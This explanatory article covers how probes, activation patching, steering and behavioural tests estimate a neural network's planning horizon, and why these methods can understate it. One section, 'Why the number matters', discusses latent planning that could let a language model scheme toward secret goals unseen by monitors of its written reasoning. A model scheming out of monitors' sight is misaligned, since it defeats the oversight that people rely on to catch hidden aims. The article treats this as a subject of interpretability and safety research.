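# Why probes and behavioural tests can understate how far ahead a neural network plans

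## What a planning horizon is and how it is measured

A neural network's planning horizon is the number of future steps that affect what the network does now. For a chess program, a step is a move. For a language model, which writes text one word fragment (a token) at a time, a step can be a token, a line of reasoning or an event in a story. Researchers estimate the horizon by examining the network's internals, altering them, and testing the network on tasks that need foresight. The estimates are often small, and some are probably too small.

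A neural network receives its input, such as a chess position or a stretch of text, as a list of numbers. It processes the list in stages called layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before to compute new ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The activations at one layer and one position in the input form a hidden state, which in a large language model is several thousand numbers long. One run from input to output is called a forward pass and produces one chess move or one token. Training adjusts the network's internal multipliers until its outputs score well. Programmers don't set aside a place for plans, so if the network plans, the plan exists somewhere among the activations, in whatever format training produced.

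### Three quantities under one name

A driver travels roughly 800 kilometres from Munich to Hamburg with no map or phone. At each junction she reads the signs and takes the road marked Hamburg. How far ahead does she plan?

The driver has in mind the next turn and the name of the city she is heading for. Her *represented horizon*, the number of future steps that her mind (or a network's activations) encodes and that she uses, is about one turn. Her *look-ahead depth*, the number of future steps she works through when making a choice, is also about one, because she compares the roads at this junction without considering which junction comes next. Her *outcome horizon*, how far ahead the consequences her choices depend on are, is a day's drive. If her appointment were in Berlin instead, she would take a different road near Nuremberg, hours before either city came into view.

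Other drivers combine these quantities differently. A courier following a memorised route of forty turns has a represented horizon of forty turns but almost no look-ahead depth, because he doesn't compare options as he drives. Someone boxed in at a car park may think through twelve moves to get her car out, though she cares only about consequences within the next three minutes. These quantities can also differ within a network. A chess network that has learned which positions tend to win can choose a move that helps it win many moves later without working through the moves in between.

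Some researchers reserve the word "planning" for a combination of these. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require that a system form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. By that standard, the driver to Hamburg hardly plans, even though she reaches her destination.

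The length of a planning horizon also depends on the unit used to count it. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 2,000 stories and counted ahead in narrative events, such as a change in a character's feelings or in a relationship. The stories ran from 500 to 4,000 tokens and held about twelve events each, so one event took up between a few dozen and a few hundred tokens. The models' hidden states carried information about the type of event coming at least four events later. Other studies count single tokens and stop at eight, which is far less text than four narrative events.

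"Horizon" also has two related uses that are easy to confuse with this one, though neither refers to a measurement of what happens inside a network. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, commonly 50%. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), the "planning horizon" is a design choice about whether a software agent plans one action at a time or plans the whole sequence before it starts.

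### The instruments

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records a hidden state from each run together with what the network went on to do, trains the probe on those pairs, and measures its accuracy on fresh runs. To estimate the planning horizon, the researcher trains one probe for the next step, another for the step after, and so on, and reports the largest distance at which the probe still beats a baseline.

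A linear probe can only take weighted sums of a network's activations. For each possible answer k, it computes a score w_k · g from the activations g and a list of weights w_k, then picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues used linear probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Each of the agent's layers has 32 activations for every square of the grid. The probe used these to predict in which direction a box would next leave the square, or that no box ever would. It did far better than a probe that saw only the raw board, which is evidence that it wasn't just working out the answer from the puzzle by itself. Across the grid, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, but they didn't show how many steps ahead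 each move was.

Nonlinear probes have an extra stage that lets them detect patterns a weighted sum misses. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small nonlinear network on language models' hidden states to predict each of the next eight tokens, the final answer, and the total length of the reasoning. In a model they had trained on the test tasks, the probe's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell after that, and they called the horizon "myopic".

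The extra power of nonlinear probes makes their results harder to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Researchers used nonlinear probes to recover the state of the board from the network's activations, but the probes might have computed the board themselves when the network had not.

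In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that problem by not using a trained predictor. They compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and computed the mutual information between codes, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. High mutual information between the states before an output and the states of later tokens suggests that the model is computing ahead. The values can only be compared within one experiment, so the method shows how mutual information varies with distance but doesn't give an absolute number. High values extended further ahead on tasks that required foresight and were concentrated at the next token on tasks where local grammar was enough.

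All of these methods show at most that information is present, so researchers use activation patching to test whether the network uses it. The researcher picks two inputs that call for different later outputs, runs the network on both, copies a chosen hidden state from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The researcher then measures how often the output switches to what the second input would have produced. If the swap changes what the network does five steps later, the copied state influenced that step, but it may have done so by encoding a goal, for example, rather than a list of five steps.

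Steering also intervenes, but it adds a vector to the activations, sometimes one taken from a probe, and needs no second run. In the Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues replaced g with g + w_k at chosen squares. They added the vector for "never" along a short route and a directional vector at the start of a longer one, then counted how often the agent took the longer route. Steering the agent's walking route worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent for random vectors of similar size. Steering the routes of boxes worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors.

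Behavioural tests need no access to the network's internals. The researcher builds tasks that require a known number of steps of foresight and raises that number until the network fails. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star graphs, in which several chains of equal length fan out from a central point. The network receives a list of the links and the name of the point at the far end of one chain, and has to name the point on that chain next to the centre. All the chains look alike near the centre, so a network that beats guessing must have connected the far end of the chain to the near end. The network's score is the length of the longest chain at which it still beats guessing.

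Another behavioural test gives the network more time to compute before it acts. Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban agent stand still for five moves, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of internal computation. The plans that the probes decoded became more accurate over those rounds. Over the course of training, the agent got better at solving extra levels after such a pause as the decoded plans improved. This is good evidence of some kind of search, but again it doesn't measure how many steps ahead the agent plans.

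These methods measure different things. Probes measure the represented horizon, while patching and steering test whether the represented steps have any effect. Star graphs test look-ahead depth. To measure an outcome horizon, a researcher would have to change a distant consequence while keeping everything nearby the same, then see whether the present choice changes.

### Positive results and null results

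If a linear probe recovers a network's fifth upcoming move, and intervening on that encoding changes the move in the predicted way, then the represented horizon is at least five moves. This is a lower bound because the experiment doesn't test whether the network also represents the sixth move.

This holds only when a positive result has been confirmed. A probe can succeed because the future is predictable from the past, whether or not the network prepares for it. In the story experiments, Jung and colleagues compared their probes with predictors that saw only the text so far. The hidden states were informative about events four or more ahead, but they clearly beat both main text predictors only for the next event. Steering results were also mixed. In OLMo, pushing the activations along a probe's direction at higher strengths changed the share of events involving relationships. The same procedure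 gave no comparable control in Gemma, although the probes there predicted the next event about as well.

A null result, a measurement that finds no sign of a plan beyond some distance, is harder to interpret. An instrument can register a ten-step plan only if the network has one and the instrument can detect it, which requires looking at the right layer for the right format with enough data. A null result implies that at least one of these conditions failed, but not which. How strongly it counts against a plan depends on the detection rate. If an instrument detects a real ten-step plan 40 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no plan, someone who starts at even odds should still put the chance of a plan at about 39 per cent after a null result. With a detection rate of 95 per cent, the same result would lower that chance to 5 per cent.

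Results on star graphs show how much the measured planning horizon can depend on the method. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 managed five steps when given only the question and seven when the prompt included a few solved examples, although its weights were the same in both tests. For other models, the choice of training problems also made a difference. Those trained directly on six-step problems never beat guessing, while some trained only on shallower problems succeeded at up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues could not retrain GPT-5.4, so they treat its seven steps as a lower bound. They also cite earlier work in which small networks reached at least fifteen steps after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems.

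### A single forward pass and a written chain of thought

Each of those star-graph scores measures a single forward pass. Most current language models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The whole system may then have a very different planning horizon from any single pass.

During a forward pass of a transformer, the standard design for language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the design limits how many operations can follow one another. Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer on the next pass, which makes the result of the last layer available to the first. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through something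 a person can read. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n steps instead of n. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 sequential operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

These ceilings limit arithmetic operations, and a single planning step may take a great many of them, so the ceilings can't be converted into a number of moves. A model could raise the limit and run much longer hidden computations if it fed its unreadable hidden states back to itself instead of words. Redwood Research used a related measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) and found that depth mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years.

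Written reasoning made a large difference on the star graphs. Models that learned to trace the chain backwards in writing solved twenty-step problems, the longest the researchers tried, after only twenty training updates. Probing reveals a similar gap on counting tasks. When a language model works out in writing whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times, the nonlinear probe of Xu and colleagues predicts the final answer no better than chance until the model has counted the last digit. After that, the probe is right more than 90 per cent of the time. Each pass seems to contribute only one small step, but the system still reaches the answer.

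A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record that can understate or overstate how far ahead the model plans. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) assembles evidence that hidden states often hold a decisive part of the computation before the text shows it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), language models playing a game wrote out searches several moves deep but did not use the deeper parts to choose their moves, so counting the steps in their chains of thought would have overstated how far they looked ahead.

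### Why the number matters

People sometimes take a short measured horizon as reassurance about safety. If a network can plan only a few steps within a forward pass, they reason, any long or elaborate scheme has to pass through its written reasoning, where people can read it. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis draw a cautious version of this conclusion from the star graphs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the underlying worry that unwritten planning could allow a model to scheme, meaning to work towards secret goals, without alerting anyone who monitors its text. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but more in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, raise the possibility that standard behavioural tests systematically underestimate such planning.

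The reassurance is reasonable about long calculations that a network would have to finish in one pass. It is much weaker as evidence about distant aims, because a distant aim requires only a long outcome horizon, and the measurements are mostly of represented steps and look-ahead depth. If we probed the driver for her next few turns at any junction on her way north, we would measure a horizon of about one turn.

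## How a probe arrives at a horizon, and where future steps are lost

The horizon measured with a probe depends on which hidden state the researcher reads, what the probe must predict k steps ahead, how the researcher trains it, and which baseline and score it has to beat. Each of these choices can shorten the measured horizon without any change in the network.

### The choices behind the number

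The simplest probes read one hidden state, from one layer and one position in the text. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Future Lens* on GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion parameters. At some layers, they predicted the model's output two or more tokens later from a single state with more than 48 per cent accuracy.

In a transformer, each position can read the hidden states of all earlier ones, so a plan formed at one token can stay there until a later token uses it. A probe that reads only one state can therefore miss the plan, unless the network copies it forward to every new position. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how much such a probe can miss. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and trained probes to predict which of four options it would finally choose. A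 linear probe on one position was right 31.85 per cent of the time, averaged over the course of the written reasoning. A probe that could weigh all the positions so far was right 87.98 per cent of the time. When they trained the second kind of probe on random answers, it was right only 28.24 per cent of the time, about the rate for guessing, which suggests that it had been reading the answers from the hidden states rather than producing them itself. The mutual-information method of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also uses the whole text so far.

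The horizon a probe finds depends on its target as much as on the state it reads. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the designers of earlier probes for future tokens fixed in advance how many tokens ahead (k) to predict. A probe built for four tokens can't measure a horizon of five. The target is also usually an exact token. Suppose a model is about to say that a meeting has moved to Thursday. It might write "postponed until Thursday", "pushed back to Thursday" or "now on Thursday". The content is settled but the fourth word ahead isn't, so a probe scored on that word will do badly.

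In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead predicted properties of the whole response, such as which animal a model would choose as the main character of a story. Accuracy was high at the start of the response, lower in the middle and high again towards the end, whereas exact-token accuracy usually just falls with distance. Dong and colleagues attribute the dip to more local, token-by-token writing. It could also occur because the choice of animal stays stored at the early positions, which a probe on the current position doesn't read.

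A probe's result also depends on how it is trained. Boppana and colleagues tried several training settings for their successful probe. On the same network and activations, it scored 87.98 per cent with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) of 0.001, but about 25.5 per cent, no better than guessing, with a rate of 0.00001.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports the same problem. On a synthetic reasoning puzzle, a small probe predicted with 96.6 per cent accuracy which candidate answer the model Qwen3.5-4B was about to name. The researchers later tried a more elaborate probe on the same model and puzzle, using many more positions and with the model's thinking mode switched on. In a trial on the full sample, the probe's training error improved in only 2 of 12 runs. They abandoned that comparison and warned against treating a probe's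 failure to train as evidence that the information is missing.

Researchers usually average a probe's accuracy over many positions, but most positions in ordinary text may need no plan. Ma and Rui had language models continue passages from a large general collection of text and trained linear probes to predict the tokens ahead. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. When the models instead finished rhyming couplets, a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the first line predicted the rhyme word, on average eight tokens away, far more accurately than the general-text probe had at that distance. Ma and Rui acknowledge that some of this success may only reflect the word to be rhymed with, which the hidden state could retain without the model using it. Even so, an average over general text would have hidden the signal. For example,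 if one position in twenty carried a plan, and the probe were right 60 per cent of the time there and 10 per cent elsewhere, its average accuracy would be 12.5 per cent.

A strong baseline can also shorten the measured horizon. If the baseline is given the text so far, it will predict every step that follows obviously from that text. The probe can't improve on the baseline at those steps, so they don't count towards the horizon, even if the network planned them.

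### A 20-step plan that measures six

The final choice is how accurate the probe must be for a distance to count as within the horizon. Suppose a network holds a complete plan for its next 20 steps, and a probe reads that plan perfectly. At each step the network follows the plan with probability 0.9, and once it departs, its steps never match the plan again, even by chance.

The chance that the network is still following its plan at step k is 0.9^k, which is 0.81 at step 2, 0.43 at step 8 and 0.12 at step 20. These are also the probe's accuracies, because the researcher scores the probe against what the network did. If a distance counts only when accuracy is at least 50 per cent, the reported horizon is six steps, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. The probe decoded all 20 planned steps correctly, but the researcher marks it wrong wherever the network did something else.

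In general, with follow-through probability p and threshold θ, the reported horizon is the largest whole number k for which p^k ≥ θ, or ln θ / ln p rounded down, up to the true length of the plan. For the 20-step plan this gives:

| Chance of following the plan at each step | Horizon at a 50% threshold | At 25% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
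| 0.99 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

To score the full 20 at a 50 per cent threshold, the network would have to follow its plan with a probability of at least 0.966 at every step.

Comparing the probe's accuracy with guessing is better than using a fixed threshold, but it requires enough data. Suppose each step is a choice among four moves and the network picks at random once it is off its plan. The probe's accuracy at step 20 is then 0.12 + 0.88/4, or 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. That gap is clear with 1,000 test runs, but with 50 it is within the range of chance, and the researcher would probably report a shorter horizon.

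Language models can depart from a plan because the software that runs them usually draws each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect by going back to each position in a text, substituting other likely tokens, and letting the model finish from there. The range of final outcomes could change dramatically over the course of a text. *Forking Fast* (2026) later found that these changes were mostly smooth, with a few sharp forks. A steady 10 per cent chance of departure is therefore a simplification. A real text might have long stretches with almost no risk and then one token that strongly affects the outcome, but the average over many texts could still fall roughly as 0.9^k does.

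Researchers could also use resampling to score a probe more fairly, by comparing its prediction with the most common continuation from that point instead of the single continuation that happened. In the four-move example, the planned move is still the most likely at step 20, at 34 per cent against 22 per cent for each alternative, so a probe that read the plan would score perfectly at every distance. Resampling used to take a lot of compute, but the method in *Forking Fast* finds the forks with about a quarter of the samples.

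### Tele-Lens

Xu and colleagues at WeChat AI made the most thorough recent case for short horizons with their probe, Tele-Lens, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They asked whether a language model that reasons in writing has already planned the steps in its hidden states before it writes them.

Tele-Lens reads one hidden state at a time and transforms it with a small trained network known as a low-rank adapter:

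H′ = GeLU((H + e_k)A)B

H is the hidden state, which has 5,120 numbers in the larger of the two models. The vector e_k specifies which distance k the adapter should predict. The matrix A reduces the result to 256 numbers, which is why the adapter is called "low-rank". GeLU is a smooth curve that shrinks negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, which makes the probe nonlinear. The matrix B expands the result to its original size, and the language model's own output layer, which stays fixed during training, turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

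Xu and colleagues trained separate adapters at each layer to predict upcoming tokens, reasoning length and the final answer. The length adapter uses a layer that outputs a single number instead of a prediction over the vocabulary, and the final-answer adapter needs no distance vector.

The experiments used 12 tasks. Three need many explicit steps: deciding whether a digit count is even or odd (parity), deciding whether a path connects two points in a list of arrows (the cycle task), and finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list. Five are mathematical or logical problems, and four mainly test knowledge or reading. Every task has a fixed set of possible answers, so the final answer is always a single token.

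One of the two models was Qwen3-32B, used as released. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on these tasks. They treated this second model as an upper limit on how much planning the tasks could bring out. Its reasoning was more regular than Qwen3-32B's and averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600. They trained each adapter on roughly 2.4 million hidden states.

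The parity results are the clearest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's average probability for the right final answer is 0.49 after the fourth digit from the end and 0.51 after both the third and the second, where guessing would give 0.50. It jumps to 0.97 after the last digit and peaks at 0.99. Qwen3-32B shows a similar jump, from 0.51 to 0.94. On the cycle task, too, the answer becomes readable only when the model has traced a complete path or returned to where it started.

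On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe can partly predict the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. But these early predictions are less accurate than the same model's answers when it is told to reply immediately, so Xu and colleagues call them a "gist" and not a plan. Predictions of how long the reasoning would be were mostly poor. They were good for parity and for the sums, but in those tasks the length of the reasoning follows the length of the input, which is already available to the model.

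### The strongest form of the myopic reading

Xu and colleagues' case for a "myopic" horizon is strongest on parity. When one digit remains uncounted, the model has the running count in its own text and the whole string in its prompt. It could work out the final answer by reading one more digit and doing at most one addition, but the probe doesn't detect that answer.

The models can't give the answer when asked for it immediately, either. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 46.8 per cent on parity and 45.4 per cent on the cycle task, where guessing gives 50 per cent on both. It scored 8.4 per cent on the sums, where guessing gives 10 per cent. With written reasoning, it scored 80.9, 96.6 and 94.7 per cent on the three tasks. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar pattern in school arithmetic. When two Qwen 2.5 models were stopped before their first step of reasoning and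 asked for the answer, accuracy on 200 word problems was 1.5 per cent.

If all this is right, then on tasks made of many dependent steps, a better probe wouldn't find the answer, because the network hasn't computed it yet. Han and colleagues provide some independent support. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in their puzzles, their probe could read the eventual answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, against 18.6 per cent for guessing. To check that the probe could detect an answer signal, they added an artificial one to the hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, it raised accuracy to 31.7 per cent. A natural signal of that form and strength would therefore have shown up, though the model might encode the answer in some other form.

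### What survives the objections

The limits of linear probes matter less here because Tele-Lens is nonlinear and had plenty of data. However, its 256-number bottleneck can't capture every possible code.

The result for final answers on the many-step tasks also withstands the other objections. "Even" and "odd" are single tokens, so paraphrase isn't an issue. The parity probabilities are measured at specific moments in the count, not averaged over text that needs no plan. A wandering plan is unlikely to explain the result, since the 7-billion-parameter model gets 98.3 per cent of the parity problems right. When the model answers directly, it can draw on every hidden state and still guesses, so the usually serious objection about reading a single hidden state doesn't apply here.

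This establishes a short look-ahead depth within a forward pass. It is much weaker evidence about the represented horizon, because a model can represent its next steps without representing their result. Someone counting a jar of coins knows what to do for the next ten minutes but not whether the total will be odd. The token predictions are consistent with this. Tele-Lens predicted upcoming text furthest ahead on parity and the cycle task, because the reasoning there follows a regular pattern, even though the answer could not be predicted from the early states.

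Poor predictions of length are weak evidence for the same reason. "Follow the arrows from the first point until you reach the second or return to the start" is a complete plan for the cycle task, but it doesn't specify how many arrows there are.

The token results are the most likely to understate planning, because the probe reads only one state, has to predict exact tokens, covers at most eight tokens ahead, and is trained on a single sampled continuation. Xu and colleagues allow for the sampling by accepting any of the probe's top five predictions, which also helps with near-synonyms. But the drop after two tokens is still better read as a lower bound on the planning horizon. Xu and colleagues reason that a precise overall plan "should, in principle, be measurable by these probing targets", but all three targets could miss a plan stored as a topic or an intended conclusion, or one left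 at an earlier position.

A probe with access to more of the text seems to recover more than the "gist" on knowledge questions. Boppana and colleagues' many-position probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answers to MMLU questions with high accuracy from the beginning of the reasoning. On one question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 per cent confident before the reasoning started. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

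Han and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-8B, where their many-position probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points before the model had mentioned any option. Xu and colleagues tested two different models, so the results aren't directly comparable. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Boppana and colleagues' probe started near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote. A better probe lengthens the horizon much more when the model could have answered from memory than when it has to work the answer out.

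A late spike also doesn't show when the model decided on its answer, since a probe can succeed because the model is about to write a particular word. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, 39 per cent four tokens before, and 86 per cent one token before. Two tokens afterwards it was back to 39 per cent. This doesn't explain the earlier flat stretch for parity, which the direct-answer scores still explain best.

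### Plans that change along the way

A model might also plan a long way ahead and then change its plan. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that this happens systematically. A prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model would produce itself, so at first the model is unsure which continuations fit. They describe its plan with Bayes' rule:

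P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

Here s is a possible response, I is the text so far, P(s) is the probability the model assigns to s for this kind of task in general, and P(I | s) is how well s fits this particular text. Early on, P(I | s) is vague and P(s) dominates. As the model writes more, the text becomes more familiar, P(I | s) sharpens, and the plan shifts and then settles. On this account, early hidden states predict later output badly because the model later revises the plan they encode.

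To test this, they had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each write 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Each list started from a different height, and the models always chose their most probable token. A linear regression then predicted later guesses from the hidden states. The share of variation it explained fell steeply with distance, which is consistent with ordinary myopia. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, roughly three guesses ahead, the share rose later in the list, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen.

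So two researchers using the same regression at the same distance could reach opposite conclusions, depending on where in the list they looked. It is less certain that settling plans are the cause. Models that always pick the most likely token often start repeating themselves, and a repeating list is easy to predict without any plan. A predictor given only the earlier guesses would help distinguish planning from repetition. The regressions also used thousands of activations but only 69 lists, and Yan and colleagues report how well the regressions fit without mentioning lists held back for testing.

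The steep fall with distance is open to doubt too. The output has no randomness, so the prompt and the starting height determine the entire list, and everything needed to predict the sixtieth guess is available at the first. At greater distances, this information is harder for a linear regression to extract, or the network has computed less of it so far.

Their second experiment looked for the false first steps directly. The models received 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the series, then had to continue again from only the 64 numbers they had generated. When the true average was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own, as the theory predicts. But across all seven averages tested, Llama's first number moved significantly closer to the true average in three cases and significantly further away in two, and none of Qwen's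 differences was significant. Yan and colleagues also caution that free-form text may behave differently.

If a network changes its plan partway through, a probe trained on the final text can give a misleading picture of the original plan. Say a network plans 20 steps and at step 5 replaces the rest of the plan. A probe that predicts step 10 from the opening state is scored against the replacement, which didn't exist when the network formed that state. If the replacements are unpredictable, the probe learns to ignore the original plan, and its accuracy falls to the baseline, as it would if there had been no plan. If they are predictable, for example because the first guess is always 12 too low, the probe can learn the correction and succeed. The researcher may then credit the opening state with a plan the network hadn't yet made.

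Such a probe can detect an abandoned plan only if the model keeps most of its plans. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked about a line of Python 3 code and at first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer climbed to 90 per cent. At the 38th step, the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and the probe switched to another option. All the earlier readings were errors when scored against the final answer, but they appear to have tracked what the model would have said at the time. The probe had learned to use early signals because the early answer was also the final one on most questions. If the model had usually changed its answer, the same training would have taught the probe not to report early answers.

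Boppana and colleagues also cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer immediately, which avoids this dependence. A model with a plan it will later drop should give the same answer each time it is stopped at that point, whereas a model with no answer yet should guess.

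## Plans that a linear probe cannot read

Even a probe that reads the right hidden state at the right moment can detect only the kinds of pattern it is built for. A linear probe can detect a future step only if some weighted sum of the activations is high when that step is coming and low when it isn't. A hidden state can completely determine the next step even if no such sum exists.

### Two bits and a turn

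Suppose a robot walks along a north-south corridor with an exit in one of the side walls. Its network stores two bits, a and b. Bit a is 1 if the robot faces south and 0 if it faces north. Bit b is 1 if the exit is in the west wall and 0 if it is in the east wall.

| Facing | Exit | a | b | Next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | East | 0 | 0 | Right |
| North | West | 0 | 1 | Left |
| South | East | 1 | 0 | Left |
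| South | West | 1 | 1 | Right |

The next turn is "left" exactly when the bits differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). If the four cases are equally likely, knowing only one bit leaves the chance of a left turn at 50 per cent, but knowing both determines the turn.

A linear probe computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts "left" when s is positive. To classify both left turns correctly, it needs w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. To classify both right turns correctly, it needs c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. These two sums can't both hold, so the probe gets at least one of the four cases wrong and its accuracy is at most 75 per cent. It can reach that by predicting "left" unless both bits are 0.

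Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, does worse. It turns the score into a probability of "left", 1/(1 + e^−s), and minimises the average of −log(probability given to the correct turn). For each input, this loss is log(1 + e^x), where x is −s for a left turn and s for a right turn. The four values of x add up to zero whatever the weights. Because log(1 + e^x) curves upwards, its average is lowest when all four values are zero, so the trained probe gives "left" a probability of 50 per cent for every input. A researcher would probably conclude that the network doesn't represent its next turn.

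A probe that can multiply activations can detect whether the bits differ, because the score a + b − 2ab − ½ is positive when they differ and negative when they match.

Larger networks may be less prone to this problem. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that trained models often have a direction in their activations for the XOR of two features, so a linear probe can read the XOR. In the paper's toy network, reading the XOR took larger weights than reading one of the original features. Researchers often penalise large weights when they train a probe, which would favour the original feature.

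The network may also store the two bits some time before it combines them. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to predict rows of cells in which each new cell was the XOR of three cells in the row before. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the three cells but did no better than chance on their XOR. After the second layer, they read the XOR with 98.4 per cent accuracy. At the first layer, then, the network had the inputs to the XOR but hadn't yet computed it. Similarly, a robot that has stored only its heading and the side of the exit hasn't yet chosen a turn.

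### Usable information

The amount of information a probe finds therefore depends on the probe as well as the hidden state. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Let X be the hidden state, Y the future step and V the family of probes that the researcher allows. The uncertainty that remains after the best probe in V has read X is

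H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that probe f gives to the step that actually follows, E is the average over many runs, and "inf" is the lowest value that probes in the family can reach or approach. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing the hidden state:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means that the probe receives no input, so it has to make the same prediction every time. For the robot's turn, H_V(Y | ∅) is one bit. Given the activations, the best linear probe still assigns a probability of 50 per cent to each turn, so its remaining uncertainty is also one bit and the usable information is zero. If V includes probes that use products of activations, the remaining uncertainty falls to zero and the usable information is one bit.

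If the probe family V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information. Usable information can be lower for a restricted family because its best probe may predict worse than the best possible function. If the restricted family includes every constant prediction, the starting uncertainty is the same in both cases, so any extra prediction error lowers the usable information by an equal amount.

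Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them and learn the opponent's plans, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from them. Decryption adds a great deal of usable information, although it adds no mutual information. The second layer of Gray's transformer did something similar when it made the XOR readable.

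A measured horizon therefore depends on both the network and the family of probes. In principle, allowing more kinds of probe can lengthen the measured horizon but never shorten it. In practice, a richer family needs more data because its probes overfit more easily. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a version of the measure that counts only usable information that a second variable does not already provide. Here, that variable could be the text so far.

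### Othello-GPT

The best-known example of an apparently nonlinear code represents the current state of a board, not a plan. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and trapping a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the trapping player's colour. The network's only input was the list of squares played, but its top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01 per cent of the time.

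Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

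A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the colour of the player to move and that of the opponent. The probe's best accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

The old labels had turned the task into an XOR. The players alternate, so whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whether the turn is odd or even. A linear probe could still identify the empty squares, which made up about 53 per cent of the total. If it guessed the colour of the rest, it would be right about 76 per cent of the time overall, close to what the linear probes achieved.

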